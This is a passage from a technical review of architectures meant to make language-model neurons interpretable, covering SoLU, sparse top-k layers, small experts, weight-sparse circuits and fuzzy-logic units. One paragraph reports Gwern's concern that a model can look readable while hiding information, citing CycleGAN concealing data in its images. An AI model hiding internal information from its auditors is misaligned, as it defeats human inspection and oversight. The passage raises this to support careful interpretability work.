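A weaker rival explanation is that the LayerNorm makes training easier in general. A LayerNorm in the same position also helps GeLU models, which have no suppressed features to recover. But the benefit that Shleifer and colleagues measured was probably several times smaller than SoLU's penalty. This comparison is rough, because a model with badly scaled activations may gain more from normalisation.

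Replacing the LayerNorm with multiplication by a constant could test whether it restores performance by correcting the scale of the layer's outputs or by recovering hidden features. The constant would give the outputs the right size on average, but it would not enlarge them more on tokens where they are small, so features spread across many neurons would stay weak. If performance still recovered, small outputs were the problem. If it didn't, hidden features would be a more likely explanation, although the size of SoLU's outputs also varies from token to token, and that variation might itself hurt training. Elhage and colleagues report no experiment of this kind.

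The recovery in performance with a LayerNorm is some evidence that networks benefit from spreading features over several neurons, but even a clear recovery would be weaker evidence that they do so because neurons are scarce. SoLU penalises any feature that doesn't line up with a neuron, whether or not features outnumber neurons. A layer with exactly as many features as neurons, all rotated away from the neuron axes, would lose performance under SoLU if training could not easily rotate them back, and a LayerNorm might restore it.

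### When top examples become the target

Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to the paper. They had hoped that a neuron whose strongest activations share a single meaning would tend to have a single meaning overall. Further experiments made them doubt this, at least for models optimised to make strong activations monosemantic. They now think that the examples that most strongly activate a neuron are probably a poor guide for designing architectures, though a clear theme among them may still show that the neuron represents one feature more strongly than others.

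SoLU can make a neuron's strongest activations cleaner just by pushing other features into its weak activations. Foote similarly describes the polysemanticity as having moved into other neurons and the LayerNorm instead of disappearing.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Towards Monosemanticity* by sampling the full range of activation. An annotator scored each unit on their confidence in a hypothesis about it, how consistently the hypothesis explained activations of different strengths, and whether it explained the unit's effect on the output. In a one-layer model with 512 ReLU neurons, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis about it. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

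The evaluators in the SoLU study had found a theme in about a third of ordinary neurons. The models and scoring differ, so we can't attribute the whole contrast to sampling, but it shows how much judgments of the same kind of neuron can vary. Nobody has published such scores for SoLU neurons after the LayerNorm, though they would be the most direct check on the original result.

### Is a partly readable model better?

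In a companion video, the team described SoLU neurons as "just night and day different to look at". *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* quotes the remark and describes the video as less careful than the paper. It also questions which features get their own neurons, since SoLU would be more useful if they were the most common or important ones. The toy models suggest that important features should get their own neurons first, but the SoLU experiments don't address this.

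In a comment on the post, the writer Gwern raises a more serious objection. Gwern suspects that there is an "interpretability tax", and that a method that seems to make a model readable without reducing its performance may only be hiding the unreadable part. Gwern compares this to CycleGAN, an image-translation network that learned to hide information in its output images. A model that only looks interpretable would then be more dangerous than one that obviously isn't, because people would trust it.

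If neurons are scarce, giving each one a single meaning either lowers performance or requires more computation. So when an architectural change makes neurons more readable without doing either, the mixing has probably moved elsewhere. SoLU fits this pattern well, because the version without LayerNorm performed much worse and the version with it apparently kept the mixed features. This argument is weaker when mixing arises by accident, because a network may then become more readable without losing performance or needing more computation, as Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks sometimes did.

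Gwern also worries about how researchers choose methods. If they keep whatever appears interpretable and performs well, they will tend to keep methods with hidden parts that their tests can't detect. This requires no intent from the researchers or the network, since training only lowers the network's loss. One step in SoLU's development fits this pattern. The team adopted the LayerNorm because it restored performance while the neurons still looked readable, but they were looking at activations from before the LayerNorm. They then examined the activations after it and published what they found.

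Elhage and colleagues raised the danger of false confidence themselves, but they still consider SoLU a net gain because it helped them understand many more features than before, including in the first MLP layer, where they had been stuck. Their judgment seems right if the goal is to discover what sorts of features language models contain. The base64 neuron affects the output whatever else the layer represents, and a catalogue of such neurons is useful even if it is incomplete.

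The gain is doubtful for other purposes, such as checking whether a model represents some dangerous piece of knowledge. Completeness matters for such a check, and SoLU may have reduced it. If an auditor finds no neuron for the knowledge, it could still be in the SoLU model's lower tier, where it would be harder to find than in an ordinary model.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents this as a warning about local constraints. SoLU makes the neurons within one layer compete, but the network as a whole still benefits from compressing its features, and the next operation made that possible. The survey cites this as a reason to constrain the entire network at once, for instance by training it with most of its weights at zero.

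## Limiting the number of active neurons and connections

SoLU shrinks weak activations, but the LayerNorm after it can enlarge them again. A layer that sets most of its neurons to exactly zero avoids this problem because it leaves nothing to enlarge. Bricken and colleagues tried this kind of sparsity before they turned to sparse autoencoders, and even trained models with only one active neuron at a time. That rules out superposition, which needs more active neurons than active features, yet individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues attributed this to the loss function used to train language models, and concluded that no change to the architecture could make such models fully monosemantic.

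### Why a sparse layer can still mix features

Their argument uses a layer with a single neuron, which is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. The model's prediction can depend only on whether the neuron is on, so the model divides its probability evenly among the tokens still possible given that state. The cross-entropy loss is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

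If the neuron fires only for A, the model is certain on a quarter of the inputs and has three candidates left on the rest. If the neuron fires for A and B, two candidates always remain:

$$\text{A only: } \tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82, \qquad \text{A and B: } \ln 2\approx 0.69.$$

The mixed neuron has the lower loss, so training favours it.

This depends on how common the features are. An on-off neuron provides the most information when it fires on half the inputs. If A occurred on half the inputs and the other three features on a sixth each, a neuron that fires only for A would give a loss of about 0.55, and one that fires for either A or B would give about 0.61.

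The result also depends on the loss function, a point Bricken and colleagues make in general terms. Language models train on cross-entropy, but if the model minimised the squared error of its probabilities instead, the two arrangements would tie. With a neuron for A only, the error is 0 on A and $(\tfrac23)^2+2(\tfrac13)^2=\tfrac23$ on each of the other three features, which averages to $\tfrac12$ over all four. With a neuron for A and B, the error is $(\tfrac12)^2+(\tfrac12)^2=\tfrac12$ on every input.

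The example's most important assumption is that neurons are scarce. With four neurons, each could represent one feature and the loss would be zero, so mixing features would gain nothing. With 1,000 equally common features and 100 neurons, only one of which is active at a time, giving each neuron ten features leaves a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. Dedicating 99 neurons to one feature each and leaving the last for the other 901 gives $0.901 \ln 901 \approx 6.1$. Dedicating neurons to single features therefore leads to a much higher loss when neurons are scarce, but with 1,000 neurons every feature could have its own and the loss would be zero. The example also assumes that nothing else in the network can distinguish A from B, but a transformer's attention and other MLP layers might.

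Sparse activations alone therefore don't prevent neurons from mixing features. It is less clear that neurons would still be badly mixed in a layer that is both sparse and very wide. Language may contain too many features for any practical layer to have enough neurons for all of them, but a wide layer might have nearly enough for the most important ones.

### Eight active neurons out of thousands

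Korznikov and colleagues built such a layer for their Sparse Transformer, the model whose middle layer they later compressed to produce mixed neurons. Each MLP layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\cdot\text{TopK}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\bigr),$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the others to zero. With $k=2$, the values $(3, -1, 0.5, 2)$ become $(3, 0, 0.5, 2)$ after the ReLU and $(3, 0, 0, 2)$ after the top-k step. The layer's output is then a sum of at most $k$ columns of $V_{\text{out}}$, each multiplied by one neuron's activation.

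The models have five layers and a residual stream with 256 coordinates. They train on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models, one for each combination of seven widths, from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer, and five settings of $k$ (8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit). They chose the model with 8,192 neurons per layer and $k=8$ for closer study. On average, each of its neurons fires on about one token in 1,000.

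Top-k layers tend to produce dead neurons, because a neuron that never reaches the top $k$ gets no gradient and can't improve. Every 1,000 training steps, the researchers gave new random weights to any neuron that fired on fewer than five tokens in a million. In the chosen model, 3.5 per cent of neurons were still dead. Doubling the width at the same $k$ raised this to 22.9 per cent.

To test the neurons, GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random ones from its strongest examples. It then used the description to sort 20 new examples into ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. The AutoInterp score is the share it sorted correctly, so guessing would score 0.5:

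| Model | Neurons per layer | AutoInterp score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, $k=8$ | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model scores 0.366 above chance, compared with 0.105 for the dense model with equal loss. Width alone explains little of this difference, since the dense model with 8,192 neurons has a raw score of only 0.667, before subtracting chance.

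The test sampled active examples in proportion to their strength, which covers more of a neuron's range than a list of top examples would. For the invented neuron described earlier, it would pick recipes more often than contracts. But a dense ReLU neuron can be active on a large share of all tokens, and a sparse one on very few. Part of the gap may arise because the dense neurons are also scored on weak activations, which the sparse model doesn't have. Scoring the dense neurons only on their strongest one in 1,000 activations would show how much sparse training adds beyond the effect of the cut-off. The lack of weak activations is still a benefit when tracing what a network does, because activations that have been removed can't affect the output.

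Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand, at several levels of activation. Each had a recognisable theme, such as verbs of planning, loud noises, or the moral at the end of a story.

They then looked for small circuits. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with probability 0.98. With only 11 neurons left on, the probability of "eat" was 95 per cent of its original value. Switching off only those 11 reduced it to a fifth. The circuit includes neurons for the words "for", "something" and "to", a neuron for a character's hunger, and later neurons that promote verbs. Forcing the hunger neuron to a large negative value made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons reproduced 95 per cent of the prediction, and the median circuit had 12. These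 numbers are not comparable with the roughly 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed in Llama, because each circuit here explains one prediction on one prompt.

### The price in width

To see what sparsity costs, Korznikov and colleagues fitted the final losses with a simple formula. If $M$ is the number of neurons divided by 256,

$$L(M,k) = 1.696\; M^{-0.038}\; k^{-0.015}.$$

To keep $L$ constant as $k$ falls, $M$ has to grow as $k^{-0.015/0.038}$, or about $k^{-0.4}$. Reducing $k$ from 64 to 8 therefore requires $8^{0.4}\approx 2.3$ times as many neurons in the layer. The extremes of the reported confidence intervals give a range of about 1.9 to 3.0 for this factor.

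Without the extra width, the same change raises the predicted loss by 3 per cent, or about 0.044 nats. The formula isn't very accurate for differences this small. It predicts a loss of 1.441 for the main sparse model, but the actual loss is 1.466, so the error is more than half the size of the effect. All 35 models started from the same random seed, so the variation in loss between runs is unknown.

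The factor of 2.3 compares two sparse models. The overhead is larger relative to an ordinary dense model, because the main sparse model has eight times as many neurons as a dense model with the same loss. The top-k step also doesn't save much computation by itself. The layer has to calculate all 8,192 inputs to find the eight largest, so it can skip work only in the second matrix.

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that studying a five-layer model trained on children's stories reveals little about abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world. Most of the model's neurons respond to surface patterns, the states of characters, and the conventions of simple stories. A layer of 8,192 neurons may be wide enough for these stories but far too narrow for text from the whole web.

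Results on web text are less encouraging, though they come from a harsher restriction. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied the top-k rule to the hidden state that each block passes to the next, instead of to the MLP neurons. In their largest model, only 64 of 2,048 coordinates could be active at a time in all but the last two layers. Introducing the restriction gradually over the first fifth of training greatly improved convergence, but perplexity still rose from 9.33 to 11.63. This is an increase of 0.22 nats in loss, about twenty times the typical difference between SoLU models and their baselines. Accuracy on the easier ARC science questions fell from 64 to 33 per cent, not far above guessing. Takahashi and colleagues describe performance as largely preserved, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

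The coordinates became more selective. A measure of how widely a coordinate's activation spreads over the vocabulary fell from 8–9.5 in most layers of the ordinary model to 6–7. A value of 9.4 corresponds to an even spread over about 12,000 kinds of token, and 6.5 to about 700. Setting most activations to zero automatically causes some of this decrease. The measure also doesn't capture whether those 700 kinds of token have anything in common.

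### Choosing neurons without checking them all

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, reduces the cost of width by choosing neurons before computing them. A small gating network produces a score for every neuron and keeps the $k$ highest, with $k=8$ in all the experiments. If $g_i$ is the score of a chosen neuron, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i\,:\,g_i\neq 0} g_i\,\bigl(w^{\text{in}}_i\cdot x\bigr)\,w^{\text{out}}_i .$$

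The full layer adds up several such sums, each with its own neurons. Scoring a million neurons separately would be as slow as computing them, so Schug uses product keys, an earlier technique that arranges the neurons in a grid. The gating network computes one score for each row and one for each column, which is only 2,000 scores for a million neurons. A neuron's score is the sum of its row's and its column's. With row scores $(5, 2, 1)$ and column scores $(4, 3, 0)$, the best two of the nine neurons are both in the first row, with scores of 9 and 8. The top $k$ neurons always lie in the top $k$ rows and top $k$ columns, so for $k=8$ only 64 combinations need checking.

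The neurons have no activation function, so once the scores are fixed, the layer is a linear map of rank at most $k$ and can be analysed with ordinary linear algebra. The full layer is still nonlinear, because the choice of neurons and the scores $g_i$ both depend on $x$. Each chosen neuron multiplies two linear functions of the same input, much as a gated unit does.

Removing the nonlinearity improved performance. Among models with 1.2 billion parameters, the one without an activation function in this layer had a perplexity of 18.19. Adding one raised perplexity to 20.64 with Swish (another name for SiLU), 20.84 with GeLU and 21.09 with ReLU, an increase in loss of 0.13 to 0.15 nats. One plausible reason is that ReLU would set any chosen neuron with a negative value to zero, and the layer uses so few neurons that losing some would hurt performance.

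Schug also trained models with different kinds of MLP layer at four compute budgets, from $10^{17}$ to $6\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, and looked for the best model size at each. The new layer performed better than ordinary and gated MLP layers at every budget and was competitive with existing sparse designs. It has far more parameters for the same amount of computation, and in the largest models each token uses less than 0.1 per cent of the MLP parameters. Training times can still differ for the same number of operations, because current chips are much faster at dense computation than sparse.

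This matters because earlier sparse layers became more readable only at a higher loss or with more computation. But the evidence that these neurons are readable is much weaker than the evidence on performance. It comes from a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, and Schug examined combinations of neurons instead of individual ones. Each token's scores form a long vector that is zero except at the chosen neurons, and the layer processes two tokens similarly when their vectors are similar. In the second layer, these vectors formed clusters for punctuation, forms of the verb "to be", and characters' names, with pronouns close to the names.

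Searching for the nearest matches to a new token gave similar results. Matches for "dog" in "big dog named Max" included "bunny", "kitten" and "mouse", but matches for "wore" had no apparent connection to that word. To test whether the neuron scores affect predictions, Schug ran prompts such as "The turtle was" but replaced the layers' neuron scores with those from a prompt about a different noun. This moved the prediction part of the way towards the other noun's adjective. Swapping the scores at the noun had a larger effect than swapping them at "was", which suggests that the network retrieves the association when it processes the noun.

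None of this shows that single neurons are monosemantic. Eight neurons can have a clear meaning together even if each takes part in many unrelated combinations, as Hinton and colleagues' word-set units did. A simple next step would be to run the AutoInterp test used on the Sparse Transformer on Schug's neurons.

### Small experts

Schug's layer is an extreme form of a mixture of experts. An ordinary mixture-of-experts layer contains several complete MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a layer is equivalent to a single wide MLP. Its hidden vector joins the activations of all the experts, each multiplied by its routing weight. Most of this vector is zero because most experts receive a weight of zero. Large companies already build models this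 way to save computation, so they might get some of the benefits of wide, sparse layers without extra effort.

Some designs use many very small experts, in the hope that each will handle a single concept. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) uses up to 262,144 experts per layer and combines them so that the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. PEER, an earlier design by Xu Owen He, uses single neurons as experts and chooses them with product keys, like Schug's layer, but its experts have an activation function.

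Yang and colleagues compared several of these designs on chess. They trained small language models to predict the moves of recorded games and then checked how well individual units matched facts about the board. "Coverage" takes the best unit for each fact and measures its accuracy as a detector, counting both misses and false alarms. "Reconstruction" measures how well one can recover the board from the units. All the models used the same number of active parameters:

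| Layer | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet (better of two versions) | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch (eight ordinary experts, two active) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X (Yang and colleagues' design) | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU, PEER and Monet were intended to be more interpretable or more finely divided than a standard layer, but all three scored below plain GeLU. Yang and colleagues suspect that product keys caused the low scores of PEER and Monet. Experts in the same row of the grid share part of their score, so the router can't raise one expert's score without also raising its neighbours' scores. If they are right, Schug's layer should have the same weakness. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for instance by giving PEER's experts separate scores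 and repeating the chess test.

The Switch and MoE-X layers have an advantage partly because they contain more neurons. With eight experts of 2,048 neurons each, they have 16,384 units from which to pick the best detector, compared with 4,096 in the dense models. But more units aren't enough on their own, since finely divided designs, which can have many more, did worse.

MoE-X differs from Switch in two ways. Its experts use ReLU, which reduced nonzero activations in the chess model from about 4,091 to 166. Its router also favours experts likely to have few active neurons, estimating how many each will have from the average and spread of its weights, without running it. Nearly all the improvement in reconstruction came from ReLU, and coverage hardly changed. In experiments with dense chess models, Yang and colleagues found that sparser activations usually helped, but the sparsest setting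 was not always best.

Ordinary mixture-of-experts language models also seem to have neurons that are somewhat less polysemantic than those in dense models. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of code. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers on the activations of 1, 2, 4 and up to 64 neurons. A single neuron from the best expert often did nearly as well as many neurons, while dense models usually needed several. The difference was larger in models that activate a smaller share of their experts. It also appeared when a model with 1 billion active parameters was compared with a dense model from the same family with 7 billion.

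Two features of the test favour experts. The researchers searched every expert in every layer for the best neuron, which gives models with many experts more candidates. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router had sent it. If 90 per cent of those tokens were examples of the concept, a classifier that labelled every token as an example would score 0.95 on the accuracy measure they used. A neuron that detects nouns very well among one expert's tokens is a good noun detector only in combination with the router.

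The router may itself mix topics. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that training can favour sending dissimilar topics to the same expert, because topics that rarely occur together interfere very little. The same reasoning explains why a neuron might respond to both cats and cars. Each neuron in an expert could therefore have a single meaning even if the router selects that expert for several unrelated topics.

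### Removing most of the connections

Another approach limits connections instead of activity. Elhage and colleagues had considered sparse weights a poor fit for transformers because the residual stream has no privileged basis. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this problem by making every weight matrix sparse, including the one that turns tokens into vectors. Rotating the stream would then fill the zeros in those matrices with small numbers, so the sparsity gives the stream a privileged basis.

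One way to limit connections is to keep only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step and set the rest to zero. Training starts with all the weights and gradually lowers the number allowed to be nonzero. Gradients are still computed for every weight, so a zeroed weight can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models trained this way, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A mild limit on activations also leaves about one in four nonzero. Spreading a concept over several neurons would use extra connections, so the limit on connections favors keeping it on one.

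The models learned to predict Python code. To measure how many nodes a model needs for a simple task, the researchers wrote 20 tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, called a circuit, that could do it with every other node fixed at its average value. Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code.

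The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the current position, where that value determines the closing mark.

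A different circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model fail to detect that it was inside a nested list. Both the complete model and dense models of similar ability failed in this way. This successful prediction is better evidence than the size of the circuit, because it concerns behaviour that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

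Only some neurons in these circuits had a single meaning across all the training data. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may always be useful, or that their layers, with thousands of neurons, are still too narrow. The second explanation fits the one-neuron example, in which having too few neurons makes mixing concepts worthwhile.

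Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Some of this is wasted because many neurons die during training. A more fundamental cause is that current hardware is inefficient at exploiting zeros scattered irregularly through a matrix. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, larger models had both lower loss and smaller circuits, but the team could not keep models interpretable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method ever to produce a model competitive with the best dense ones.

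Gao and colleagues therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. "Bridges" connect the two before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back. The researchers trained the sparse model and the bridges together so that a computation could start in one model and finish in the other with little change in the predictions. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark in place of a double one. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

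### Do small circuits describe the model?

A search for the smallest circuit that performs a task can succeed even when the model had no reason to learn that task. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiments on a collection of simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then took a task in which the model completes a sentence with "he" or "she" and replaced the correct answers with an arbitrary rule, "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit that was right over 95 per cent of the time, with about 30 nodes compared with about ten for the original task.

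Some parts of other circuits behaved differently than they did in the full model. One node responded to men's names in the full model but to women's names in the circuit. In a task with two names, the search had not used cases where both people had the same gender. The full model chose the right pronoun in 81 per cent of these cases, while many of the circuits almost always chose the wrong one.

LayerNorm also partly causes this problem. Removing most nodes shortens the final vector, so the last normalisation enlarges what remains, and a few nodes can have a much greater effect than they had in the full model. Fixing the normalisation at its original scale made the circuits much larger but didn't fully solve the problem.

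Drori attributes these results to the search method and does not think they are evidence against sparse training itself. The results also cast less doubt on Gao and colleagues' best examples, which the team checked by intervening on individual nodes. Drori set missing nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using averages may be more faithful, but it produced larger circuits in Drori's models. The 12-neuron circuits in the Sparse Transformer also came from a search that set everything else to zero, so they need the same scrutiny. The factor of 16 will remain uncertain until someone measures it with a search that finds only mechanisms the full model uses.

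### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights without choosing a task. They set a single weight to zero, find the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short Python function that identifies those places. A function might check whether the current token is "import" or "from".

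To test a function, they restore the weight only at the positions the function selects as important, and then only at the other positions. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it at the selected positions reduces the increase to 1, the function recovers 90 per cent of the effect. If restoring it at the other positions reduces the increase only to 8, those positions account for 20 per cent. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and $1-0.2$, which is 0.8, and the pass mark is 0.75. A function that selects more than half of all positions fails automatically.

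The researchers kept the best of 100 functions for each weight, so some would pass by luck. They therefore tested each one again on ten new samples of text and counted only weights that passed reliably:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
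| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights in MLP layers. Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The sparse one has about six times as many explainable weights. The percentages changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, but the order of the four stayed the same.

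Single weights can reveal distinctions that are not visible in a neuron's activations. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model fires mainly on numbers. The functions for its nine nonzero input weights separate numbers with one, two and three digits, among other cases. A person looking only at the neuron's activations would call it a number detector and miss these distinctions.

Most of the nonzero weights in even the sparsest model have no reliable explanation. Some may have a simple role that the functions can't express, because nearly all the functions look only at a token and its immediate neighbours. For example, a weight that matters only inside an open string would probably fail the test. A function that passes identifies when a weight matters, but not what the network uses it to compute.

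## Units built as logical operations or products

Neurons with limited activity or connections still compute one weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a fixed function. Two lines of work change this operation so that each unit multiplies two values computed from the input. One gives every unit the form of a logical statement, and the other removes the activation function so that people can read a layer's computation from its weights.

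### "A and B", "A and not B"

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, starts from a difficulty with negation. An ordinary activation has no fixed value that means "fully present", so nothing in it corresponds to "not plural". If a value $B$ always lies between 0 and 1, then $1-B$ does the job. The layer therefore computes

$$A = \sigma(W_a x), \qquad B = \sigma(W_b x), \qquad h = \bigl[\,A \odot B\,;\; A \odot (1-B)\,\bigr],$$

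where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and an ordinary output matrix follows. Each pair of values gives two units, "A and B" and "A and not B". The layer has the same number of parameters as the one it replaces.

Take an invented pair in which $A$ detects nouns and $B$ detects plurals. On the token "dogs", suppose the two weighted sums are 3 and 2, which the sigmoid turns into 0.95 and 0.88:

| Token | $A$ | $B$ | $A \cdot B$ | $A \cdot (1-B)$ |
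|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| dog | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| quickly | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

For "dogs", the output matrix adds 0.84 times the first unit's column and 0.11 times the second's to the residual stream. An ordinary neuron can also compute "and", as $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ does for inputs of 0 or 1. But if $a$ is unbounded, a large enough value makes that neuron fire even when $b$ is 0, which the sigmoids prevent.

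In the first version, these units took a quarter of each MLP layer's parameter budget and GELU neurons took the rest. Oskin trained a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters for one pass over OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Its perplexity was 19.11, compared with 19.00 for an ordinary GELU model. Models with more than half the budget in logical units trained normally for a while and then diverged. With no GELU neurons, training diverged after about 16,000 steps.

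A unit built as a logical operation doesn't necessarily learn to use that structure. Beyond the first layer, $B$ mostly stayed near 0.5, so both products were about half of $A$. Fewer than ten units in the whole model clearly used both values. When Oskin trained small networks on parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s), the share of units using both values jumped from under 1 to about 48 per cent just as the networks learned the task. Next-word prediction seems to put much less pressure on the network to keep $B$ informative.

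### The grammar deficit and its repair

The first version was worse at grammar than the GELU model. It scored 78.8 per cent on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, while the GELU model scored 80.7. After a second pass over the data, the scores were 79.0 and 82.3.

Oskin's explanation is that the two units in a pair overlap:

$$A B + A(1-B) = A.$$

A pair therefore provides one standalone feature, $A$, and one product, $AB$. Two GELU neurons with the same number of parameters provide two independent features, which are mostly what a model needs for ordinary text. The losses were also concentrated in constructions that depend on earlier words, such as "ever", which needs something like a negation before it. The logical units combine only what is present at the current token.

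The repair gives some units a memory. Each has a value $M_t$ between 0 and 1 at token $t$, and carries forward a fading maximum and a fading average:

$$E_t = \max(M_t,\ \gamma E_{t-1}), \qquad P_t = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda P_{t-1}.$$

Roughly, $E_t$ means "this occurred recently" and $P_t$ means "this has been common recently". With learned fading rates and a learned gate on these units in each layer, the BLiMP score was 81.0 per cent after both the first and the second pass. These changes closed the gap after the first pass, but 1.3 points of it remained after the second.

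Some of the new units are easy to interpret. One responds to "more" and "rather" but barely to "than", the word whose score it raises. Its memory carries the signal from one to the other. The typical memory halves every 1.5 tokens, so only about 1 per cent of a signal is left after ten tokens. That is long enough for "rather than" but too short to carry a dependency directly across a long clause. Oskin did not check which of BLiMP's subtests improved, and each result comes from a single training run.

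### Crisp and dead

A value between 0 and 1 is easiest to read if it is usually close to one end or the other. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, added two penalties to push values there, and applied the same design to attention. An attention head copies a vector of values from one token to another, and here each coordinate of that vector (a channel) goes through a sigmoid or becomes one of the two logical products. For each value $v$, the penalties are proportional to

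$$|v| \quad \text{(sparsity)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad v(1-v) \quad \text{(crispness)}.$$

The first favours values near 0. It works only because $v$ is bounded. Otherwise, a network could shrink all its activations and compensate with larger output weights. The second is 0.25 at $v = 0.5$ and falls to zero at both ends of the range.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) combines the two kinds of layer in one model and explains how the crispness penalty can go wrong. If $v$ has mean $\mu$ over many tokens, then $\mathbb{E}[v^2] = \mu^2 + \text{var}$, so

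$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu - \mathbb{E}[v^2] = \mu(1-\mu) - \text{var}.$$

A detector that outputs exactly 1 on 10 per cent of tokens and 0 on the rest has $\mu = 0.1$ and a variance of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. The penalty is $0.09 - 0.09 = 0$. A unit stuck at zero has no mean and no variance, so its penalty is also 0:

| Unit | Mean | Variance | Crispness penalty | Sparsity penalty | Variance floor |
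|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on 10% of tokens, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

At a fixed mean, the crispness penalty falls as variance rises, so Oskin's description of it as a variance-minimiser isn't quite right. A useful detector and a dead unit both get the lowest possible penalty, but the dead unit is easier to reach because the penalty pushes any value below 0.5 towards 0. A unit that starts with mostly low values may therefore end up with all its values near 0. It then tends to stay there, because the slope of a sigmoid is $v(1-v)$, which leaves almost no gradient to bring it back.

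The sparsity penalty makes this worse by breaking the tie in favour of the dead unit. It especially harms conjunctions, which already fire rarely because they need two values to be high at once. In attention layers made of logical units, $A$ and $B$ were above 0.9 on less than 1 per cent of tokens with both penalties, compared with 12 to 19 per cent with the crispness penalty alone.

In the combined model, pressing the MLP values towards the ends left only 2 per cent of them both crisp and responsive to the input. Perplexity on LAMBADA, the last-word test, rose from 153 to 240. The repair is a third penalty, computed for each value over a batch of text:

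$$\text{ReLU}\!\left(1 - \frac{\text{var}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \tau = 0.003.$$

The 10 per cent detector has 30 times the required variance and incurs no penalty, while the stuck unit incurs the full penalty. When this variance floor applied from the first training step, 25 per cent of the MLP values passed and LAMBADA perplexity fell to 144.

The floor doesn't protect very rare detectors. A perfect on-off unit that fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens has variance $p(1-p)$, which is below 0.003 if it fires on fewer than about three tokens in 1,000. The neurons in the Sparse Transformer fire on about one token in 1,000. In Oskin's model, a detector that fires this rarely would incur two thirds of the maximum penalty, which pushes it to respond to more things.

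### How many units pass, and what that costs

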